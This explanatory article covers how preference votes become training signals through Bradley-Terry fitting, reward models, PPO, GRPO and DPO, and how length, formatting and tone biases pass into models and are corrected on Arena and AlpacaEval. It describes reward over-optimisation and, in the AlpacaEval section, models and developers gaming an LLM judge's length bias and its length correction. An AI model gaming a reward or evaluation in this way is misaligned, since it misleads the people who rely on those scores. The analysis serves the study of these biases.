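# Human preference votes as a training signal, and how length and style biases pass into language models

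## How a preference vote becomes a training signal

A preference vote is a person's choice of the better of two answers that language models gave to the same prompt. Developers use these votes to rank models. They also use the votes to train models, usually through a second model that learns to predict how people would vote. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

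People tend to vote for answers that are longer, more heavily formatted and warmer. A model trained on their votes picks up the same habits, often more strongly than the voters' preferences justify. This can happen because of how votes are turned into a training signal, a process based mostly on one formula, the Bradley-Terry model from 1952.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. A developer first teaches a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects human preferences and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Last, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers now add other kinds of training, notably on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer, but preference training is still the stage whose main effect is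 on style.

### A battle on the Arena

The best-known public source of votes is Arena, a website that researchers launched in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting until one seems better and then vote for it, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows which models they were only after the vote. Votes cast with the names showing do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

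*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the site's methods, gives a practical reason for asking people to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten: it is hard to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard, and much easier to ask each of them which of two answers they prefer.

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first leaderboard after about a week, ranking nine models on 4,700 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527, and Gemini 4 Argon ranked second with 1,520.

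A single vote records which answer won but not why. Turning millions of votes into a number like 1,527 requires an assumption about how people choose between answers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Every competitor $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

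When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these chances. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook.

A computer fits the scores by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, this is a simple calculation; if one wins 73 battles out of 100, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. With more models, the scores have to account for every pairing at once, and the formula can fail to fit them all. In the win rates that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older version of GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, a gap of 0.75. The older GPT-4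 beat a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, in 80%, a gap of 1.39. If we add these gaps, the formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mistral 7B Instruct in 89% of their battles, close to the actual 90%.

Other trios fit less well. The older GPT-4 split its battles with Mistral Medium evenly, and Mistral Medium won 69% of its battles with Llama 2 70B, so GPT-4 should also have won 69% of its battles with Llama 2 70B, but it won 62%. Chance could easily explain the difference, because Mistral Medium and Llama 2 70B had only 45 battles.

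The scores on the site look different because Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000, to put them in the range of chess ratings. The curve also uses powers of ten, so a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a gap of 1 in the formula above is about 174 points. The 7 points between the top two models in November 2026 mean voters would prefer the leader about 51% of the time. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, the leader should win only about 78% of the time.

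Until December 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game and so counts recent games more heavily. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from the research group then running the site, explains the switch to fitting all the votes together in one regression. One reason is that a language model with fixed weights does not improve between battles, as a chess player can between games. The post counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Arena has since added an option called style control, which includes length and formatting as separate terms in the regression.

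### From votes to a reward model

A leaderboard needs only one score per model, but training needs a score for each answer, including answers nobody has voted on. The reward model provides these scores.

Developers usually build one from an existing language model. They attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, which they read off at the last token (word fragment) of the answer. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_c$ that the person chose and the answer $y_r$ that the person rejected. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

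$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with answers in place of models. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. The loss falls to 0.05 when the chosen answer is 3 points ahead and rises to 1.31 when it is 1 point behind. Pairs that the reward model gets wrong therefore change it much more than pairs it already gets right by a wide margin, which barely change it.

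Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) include a typical pair of answers in their recipe for training reward models. A user wants to know how to get a girlfriend to cook more. The chosen answer suggests telling her how much the user enjoys her cooking, and describes the work that goes into a good meal. The rejected answer is one vague sentence about more harmonious interactions. The chosen answer is more useful, but it is also several times as long, and the training loss does not separate usefulness from length. If longer answers win more often across many pairs, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring length, regardless of why people voted as they did. In one large set of human preferences from Reddit that Xiong and colleagues list, the chosen answers are on average about 30% longer than the rejected ones.

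Other information is lost before training starts. Some early projects let annotators rate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but then recorded only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. For Llama 2, Meta included the strength of the preference in the loss, as a margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one. Lambert reports that the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because they saw diminishing improvements from it. The label "chosen" also means only that an answer was judged better than the alternative shown, so both answers may be wrong.

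### Four ways to optimise for the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged but can greatly change which answers users see. Suppose one answer in five contains a bulleted list, and the reward model always scores those answers above the rest. Then the best of 16 samples will contain a list 97% of the time. A developer can also fine-tune the language model on the winning answers, a method called rejection sampling, which makes the change permanent by altering the model itself.

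In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each score with a forecast from another trained network and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it needs no forecasting network.

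In both cases developers usually add a cost for drifting away from the starting model. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the policy writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises that difference. Developers want this penalty because the reward is only a proxy for what they want, and optimising a proxy too far (over-optimisation) can make the answers worse.

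The problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states as

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. This is optimal because the objective for a single prompt can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The policy doesn't affect $Z(x)$, so the objective is highest when the KL term is zero, which happens when $\pi$ matches $\pi^*$.

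If the starting model writes two answers equally often and people prefer one of them 73% of the time, the reward gap between them is 1. With β = 1, the ideal policy also writes the preferred answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common setting in practice, it writes the preferred answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. The policy then nearly always gives the same answer, even though the voters were split and the reward model reproduced their preferences perfectly. Actual training runs stop short of the ideal policy, and teams often rescale their rewards, so this example shows the direction of the effect but not its size in any given model.

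Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solve the equation above for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the starting model and the preference pairs:

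$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Training is then ordinary classification of pairs, with what *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls "a simple cross-entropy loss". That paper introduced DPO and found that it did about as well as PPO-based training or better, with almost no tuning. Biases in the votes can still affect the policy without a reward model, since the policy trains directly on the pairs. Many teams still use a reward model to label new pairs for further rounds of DPO.

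The last way to use votes needs no training algorithm. A developer makes several finished versions of a model, collects votes on each and releases the winner. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the Arena that drew on 2 million battles, found an undisclosed policy that let a small group of companies test many private variants and publish only the best. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let every provider test several variants before release, as far as the system's capacity allows. Each variant gets at least 1,000 votes unless the provider withdraws it, and the provider sees the results privately. This is best-of-N applied to whole models instead of answers. If the variants differ in length or warmth, the process selects the ones that voters like. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests with the developers, who can then use the same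 battles for training.

### LLM judges and ready-made reward models

Much of the "human feedback" in current training does not come directly from humans. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to choose between two answers in place of a person. A widely copied prompt from 2023 instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, explain its assessment, and end with a code for the first answer, the second or a tie. The developer can use these verdicts anywhere they would use human votes, whether to rank models, pick the best of N answers, or form chosen and rejected pairs.

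Many new teams skip human votes and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model, in large part because of the cost. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that getting the most out of human data means spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with the early batches the most likely to be thrown away. Preference data also works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so each new version needs new votes, which an AI judge can produce without a contract.

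Language models used as judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests built for reward models, according to Lambert, though they are cheaper to set up and developers use them widely. Both still depend on human votes. A ready-made reward model predicts the choices of annotators whom the team using it never met, and a judge has normally been through preference training of its own. A team that uses either one also inherits its biases.

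### Measuring with votes and training on them

The same vote can measure a model or train it, but it has to meet a much higher standard for training. In a hypothetical case where voters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the longer answer's reward is 0.2 higher.

On a leaderboard without style control, this would lower a terse model's score by about 35 points relative to a wordy model's. That distortion matters, because only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026. But it is limited by the voters' actual bias, and it disappears between two models that write at the same length. Individual voters' random errors also average out, because each score is based on thousands of battles.

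If the same 0.2 goes into a reward and a model is trained on it with β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes the long version 88% of the time where the starting model wrote it half the time. Halving β raises the figure to 98%. The error isn't cancelled by a rival answer of equal length, because the policy is free to move toward whatever scores well. As it moves, it also begins to write answers unlike those people voted on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward has to stay accurate while an optimiser searches for answers it overrates, whereas a ranking only has to be right on average about answers the models were going to write anyway.

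The leaderboard may not show the harm done by training on votes that favor longer answers. Bradley-Terry scores depend only on differences between models, so if every developer trains on the same bias and every model becomes wordier by the same amount, the scores stay the same.

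## When a preference for length or formatting is a bias

Training on votes that favour long answers does harm only if voters are wrong to favour them. Often they are right, because the longer answer contains more of what they needed. Their preference is a bias only to the extent that they favour the extra length more than it helps them.

To put a number on this, take two versions of an answer, one longer than the other but otherwise the same. Let $p$ be the share of voters who pick the longer version. Let $q$ be the share who would pick it if they had read both in full, knew which claims were true and had put the answer to use. The length bias is the gap between the two on the Bradley-Terry scale:

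$$b=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If 60% of voters pick the longer version and 52% would still pick it with that knowledge, the bias is about 0.33. If 60% would still pick it, there is no bias. Style bias is the same gap for two versions that differ in lists, headers, bold text, emojis or warmth.

Votes measure $p$ but not $q$. A 60% win rate for longer answers is equally consistent with voters valuing the extra length correctly and with voters overrating length that is worthless. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*, where they use a more formal definition. They call a feature spurious if it has no further bearing on an answer's actual quality, given the prompt and the answer's other features. They note that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features are spurious. Their definition also classifies each feature as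 a whole, so length can count as relevant even though it is padding in many answers. The gap $b$, by contrast, allows length to be partly useful and partly overrated.

### Correlation, cause and error

In votes on Compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Arena, longer answers tend to win. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) warns that this correlation doesn't show a bias, since a longer answer may also be more complete. Completeness would then be a confounder that affects both the length of an answer and the vote, so longer answers would tend to win even if no voter cared about length. Arena similarly acknowledges that the warm tone it analyzed may go together with better answers.

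The causal effect of length is how much the vote would change if only the length changed. This effect can be reasonable, because readers may want the extra detail. Length bias requires length to cause an error of judgment, meaning a vote that the voter would take back on learning more.

An experiment with lawyers shows how hard it is to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as analytical depth and precision. Practising lawyers preferred the draft meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that draft was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer draft would have matched the intended ranking far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

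Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their pairs again. The team kept each excellent draft but regenerated the weaker one so that it was now longer than the excellent draft by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent draft had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. The lawyers chose the excellent draft 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

Suppose that being longer helps a draft exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changed. Then length accounts for the whole drop of 26.7 percentage points, because the excellent drafts lost the benefit of being longer and took an equal penalty for being shorter. Length had therefore added half of the drop, or 13.3 points, to their original win rate. That is about two-thirds of their original lead over 50%, though the uncertainty is wide (roughly 44% to 94%).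 This isn't an estimate of bias, because a model may use 600 more words for useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues say that their design can't rule this out. In the original pairs, though, a bigger gap in length did not detectably increase the preference for the longer draft. That is a little odd if the lawyers wanted the extra content, and it suggests they may have used length as a rule of thumb.

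### Changing one trait at a time

A cleaner approach is to compare a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single trait. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence listing three benefits of exercise, which they turn into a numbered list of the same benefits to test for style bias. If people prefer the list, the formatting is presumably the reason.

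In practice a language model writes the second version, and it usually changes more than the instruction asks for. It also corrects spelling and grammar and tidies the layout. If we compare the original with the rewrite, we measure the effect of all these changes together.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting the rewrite. Suppose an answer $y$ has the trait. The model first rewrites it without the trait, then rewrites that version to put the trait back. The original drops out, and the comparison is between the two rewrites:

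$$\delta=R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the score from a reward model, and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ are rewrites without and with the trait. For an answer that starts without the trait, the two rewrites happen in the opposite order. The average of $\delta$ over many answers estimates the average treatment effect, which is a causal effect averaged over a population. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so the effect of its tidying on the score should cancel out.

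Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a trait that should not matter: whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct estimate of zero. As the team added more typos, the error from comparing the original with a single rewrite grew, while the error from comparing two rewrites stayed close to zero.

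With the same correction, RATE found a much smaller effect of length in several leading reward models of the time than a simple comparison of the scores of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

I'd be more careful with length than with vowels, however.

 

The method assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes are equally likely in both directions. But a model that lengthens an answer tends to add facts, and a model that shortens one tends to drop them, so these changes may not cancel out. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the longer version of the exercise sentence has heavier prose, but it also adds jogging, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol, so a vote between the two versions is partly a vote on those additions.

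Bharadwaj and colleagues showed pairs made with RATE to paid raters, who had to justify each choice in writing. With three raters per pair, the majority chose the lengthened version only 33.7% of the time. They chose the list version of most answers. So these raters liked lists but disliked padding, at least the kind GPT-4o wrote in 2025.

### Four hard cases

A model that works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 writes a longer answer than one that guesses, and is more likely to reach 408. Voters who choose the longer answer because it is right show no length bias, however strongly length correlates with winning, and a correction that penalised length would also penalise the working. Pairs in which both answers reach 408 give better evidence of length bias. Even then, voters may reasonably prefer the answer with steps because they can check them. A preference for the longer answer is a bias when the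 extra lines only restate the question.

A recipe written as one paragraph would probably get fewer votes than the same recipe written as a numbered list, so the formatting has a causal effect on votes. This effect is not a bias, because a cook who had tried both versions would also want the list, which makes it easy to find step six while cooking. If a numbered list also gained votes in a reply to someone whose dog has just died, that would probably be a bias, because the list wouldn't help the reader.

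If someone asks whether 91 is prime, "No, it's 7 × 13" is longer than "No" and better. Four paragraphs on the history of prime numbers would add nothing the person asked for. If voters prefer the answer with those paragraphs because it looks thorough, that is a clear case of length bias.

Surge AI, which sells human annotation and so competes with free public votes, published an example from Arena in which the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The voter made an error, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117. Surge blames the answer's confident look, but one vote can't establish that. The voter may have believed the claim, and would then have chosen a short, plain version of the answer too. To call this style bias, we would need to see the vote change when the style does.

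### The argument from user choice

Some people would say that none of this needs correcting. When the Arena team first separated style from substance, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), it remarked that human preference depends on how you say something as well as on what you say. In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena argued that any non-trivial gain in score has to come from substantial improvements to a model. Spelled out in full, the case for leaving votes alone would go something like this:

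1. A vote shows which answer the voter preferred.
2. Voters are the best judges of which answer serves them better.
3. An answer that serves them better in one comparison would also serve them better in daily use.
4. A model should give people the kind of answer that most voters prefer.

Therefore developers should train on the votes as they are, with the preference for length included.

Surge AI's claim that Arena votes don't show real preferences seems too strong. Surge says that users skim for two seconds and click, and that its own staff disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes they analysed. Staff would disagree with random votes about half the time, so if the figure held across Arena, the votes would carry almost no information about quality. But in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had an AI model score the accuracy of answers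 in Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. Where the two scores differed, the answer rated more accurate won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

Haste also doesn't produce length bias by itself. Hurried voters who click at random push every result towards 50:50, and they favour long answers only if they treat length as a sign of quality. Length bias doesn't require haste either. The lawyers typically took about two minutes per comparison, and length still seems to have influenced their choices.

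A bigger problem with the claim that voters are the best judges is that people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. They can tell whether a reply is clear, friendly or easy to scan, but they would have to check whether it is true, and Arena doesn't require them to. In another of Surge's examples, the winning answer gave the wrong moment for a line that Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*, while the losing answer had it right. A 58% win rate for the more accurate answer is better than chance, but it means the less accurate answer still often wins.

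It is mostly untested whether the preferences people show in a single comparison hold up in daily use. Reading 300 unnecessary words once takes a little over a minute. Someone who reads twenty such answers a day loses about 25 minutes, and no single vote reflects that. Fradkin and colleagues point out that Arena links only some battles to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, so they cannot tell a lasting taste from a passing one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that comes closer to ordinary use. Scale, which also sells data labelling, periodically asks people during their normal chats to compare their current model's response with a rival's. People therefore vote on prompts they had their own reasons to type, but each vote still concerns a single response.

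Even if every vote were right for the person who cast it, training one model on all of them could serve many people badly. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that someone with average tastes slightly prefers an answer with emojis, by 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, which means choosing it about 52% of the time. If the reward includes that 0.1 difference and β = 0.1, the ideal policy from the previous section writes the emoji version 73% of the time, up from 50% for the starting model. The 46% of users who, by the same study's estimate, dislike emojis would then see more of them.

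The argument therefore works best when voters can immediately judge a trait's value, as with a recipe's layout, and when the model can adapt to the person asking. It works badly for confidence and padding, whose drawbacks appear later.

### Letting the question decide

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that a correction that treats all length as bias will also be wrong, because the right length depends on the question. In their view, people want a long answer to an open-ended request and a direct one to a specific question, such as what makes garlic spicy.

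Their reward model produces two scores for each answer. Training pushes the length score, $\ell$, to correlate with the number of tokens, and the quality score, $s$, not to. A third component reads only the prompt and decides how much weight, $w$, length should get:

$$r(x,y)=s(x,y)+w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Bu and colleagues built this on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it on human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They compared it with a standard reward model and two earlier corrections. One balances the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. The other, ODIN, also learns separate quality and length scores but discards the length score.

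| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the shorter answer had won | Errors when the longer answer had won | Average answer length after training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| Weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

The standard model was right less than half the time on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer. Both earlier corrections fixed many of these errors, but they made so many new ones on the other pairs that overall accuracy fell. Weighting length by prompt gave the highest accuracy of the four methods. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the language model trained with prompt weighting beat the one trained with the standard reward 37% of the time, lost 28% of the time, and tied in the rest.

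Prompt weighting's advantage over the standard model was small and did not appear in every test. It was less accurate than the standard model on technical questions from Stack Exchange (59.1% against 60.7%), and slightly less accurate when Bu and colleagues switched to either of two other base models. In all of these tests, though, it was more accurate than both earlier corrections.

A deeper problem is that Bu and colleagues used the votes to decide which questions call for length. They labelled a question "length-sensitive" if the longer answer had won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one had. If a voter mistook padding for quality, the question was still labelled length-sensitive. Higher accuracy therefore means that the reward model predicts votes better, including the mistaken ones. Testing whether a question needs a long answer would require a judgment that doesn't depend on which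 answer won, for example from people who see only the question or who have checked both answers.

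## How much length and style sway votes

Judgments of that kind take too long for public leaderboards, which collect millions of votes, so leaderboard operators use a statistical shortcut. They measure the length and formatting of every answer, add those measurements to the Bradley-Terry formula as extra terms, and estimate how people would have voted if the answers had looked alike. The method became popular after an automatic leaderboard proved very easy to game.

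### How wordy answers beat AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval measures every model against the same baseline model. Both answer the same 805 instructions, an LLM judge compares the answers, and the model's score is its win rate against the baseline. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one sentence in the prompt could change these scores substantially. When told to answer with as much detail as possible, GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time. When told to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, it won only 22.9% of the time. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's score from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got with its ordinary answers.

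To correct for this, the team fitted a logistic regression (the Bradley-Terry formula with extra terms) to the judge's choices. It gives the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths, and the last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The middle term accounts for length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the difference, and $\phi_m$ is how strongly length affects that model's results. The tanh function flattens out, so further padding has less and less effect. An answer one standard deviation longer already has 76% of the maximum effect, and an answer two standard deviations longer has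 96%.

After fitting the regression, the team sets the length term to zero and averages the probabilities over all instructions. This estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. The June 2023 GPT-4 climbed 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16, wrote answers more than twice as long and fell eight places. Preference-trained open models generally lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's length bias.

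The corrected ranking also agreed better with the Arena's. Over the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order, though the evidence is a bit weak (p = 0.07). The LLM judge had probably given length more weight than human voters did, and the correction brought it closer to them. Closer agreement with the Arena doesn't rule out length bias in the corrected ranking, because the Arena's own ranking didn't adjust for length at the time.

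A length correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of the length coefficient $\phi_m$ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

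### Style control on the Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS applied the same idea to human votes, in a post that opens by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The Arena's regression is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a model's score, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in trait $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that trait on the vote. The original version had four traits: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in Markdown, the plain-text symbols that a chat window displays as formatting. AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model, but on the Arena all models share the same one.

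Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers:

$$z_k=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right)$$

Before normalising, a 20-token difference in length counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

Because every model has its own score, the regression has to estimate the style coefficients from differences between battles involving the same models. Suppose one model usually writes twice as much as its rival but sometimes writes the same amount. If it wins more often when it writes twice as much, the estimated effect of length goes up. The regression applies that estimate to all battles, so a model that usually writes more loses the part of its score that the extra length would explain.

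LMSYS published these coefficients:

| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

As Zilinskas and colleagues describe the Arena's method, it standardises the relative difference, so each coefficient applies to a difference of one standard deviation. If two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, the answer that is one standard deviation longer therefore wins with probability

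$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.249}}=56.2\%$$

The same step gives 50.8% for lists, 50.6% for headers and 50.5% for bold. On the Arena's scale, the length effect is 43 points and the list effect is about 5.

The post doesn't give the standard deviation, so we can't convert this exactly into tokens, but plausible values give similar results. A 600-token answer and a 300-token answer have a relative difference of one third. The longer answer wins 58% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.25, 56% if it is one third, and 54% if it is 0.5. So doubling the length goes with roughly 4 to 8 extra percentage points.

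Formatting looks much more important when length is missing from the regression. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included, because answers with lists also tend to be long. The length coefficient barely changes when formatting is added.

Modest effects on single votes moved some models a long way in the ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th overall, and from 2nd to a tie for 1st on hard prompts. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first overall.

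Claude 3 Opus is an odd case because it rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone. Part of the explanation must be that the formatting terms also captured some of the effect of length. How far a model moves also depends on how unusual its style is, so a model that uses very little formatting can gain a lot even if the coefficients are small. Many models also had nearly equal scores, so a change of a few points could move a model several places.

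### Emojis and tone

By spring 2025, models on the Arena had become noticeably more emotional. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April of that year, added the number of emojis and the answer's tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of each model's responses into five categories, from very negative to very positive. The team also ran a version without length and formatting:

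| Trait | Coefficient with all terms | Coefficient with emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

LMArena's emoji coefficient is practically zero, worth less than one point on the Arena's scale, while Fradkin and colleagues found a slight average preference for emojis in Arena votes. The results may differ because LMArena's coefficient measures the effect of emojis with tone held fixed, and emojis tend to accompany a cheerful tone. LMArena's example of a very positive answer is full of them. If people like emojis mainly as a sign of friendliness, the tone coefficients will include most of the effect.

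LMArena also published the raw win rates by tone. Each cell shows how often an answer with the tone on the left beat one with the tone at the top:

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 64.8% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| Negative | 35.2% | – | 36.1% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| Neutral | 46.0% | 63.9% | – | 41.4% | 36.3% |
| Positive | 59.7% | 70.7% | 58.6% | – | 45.0% |
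| Very positive | 57.0% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | – |

In the regression, the tone coefficients are all less than a fifth of the length coefficient. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time in this table, but that figure may overstate the effect of tone because it isn't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long they were.

Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones, and beat negative ones nearly two times in three. LMArena's examples suggest that, if they are typical, the tone labels partly track whether the answer was right. In the very negative example, the model is asked when Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time and calls the question nonsense, which is harsh but correct. In the negative example, it complains about the wording of a puzzle and gets the answer wrong.

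With tone and emojis included, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped.

### Style control since 2025

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which looked at votes from April to July 2025, found the style-control coefficients fairly stable over time.

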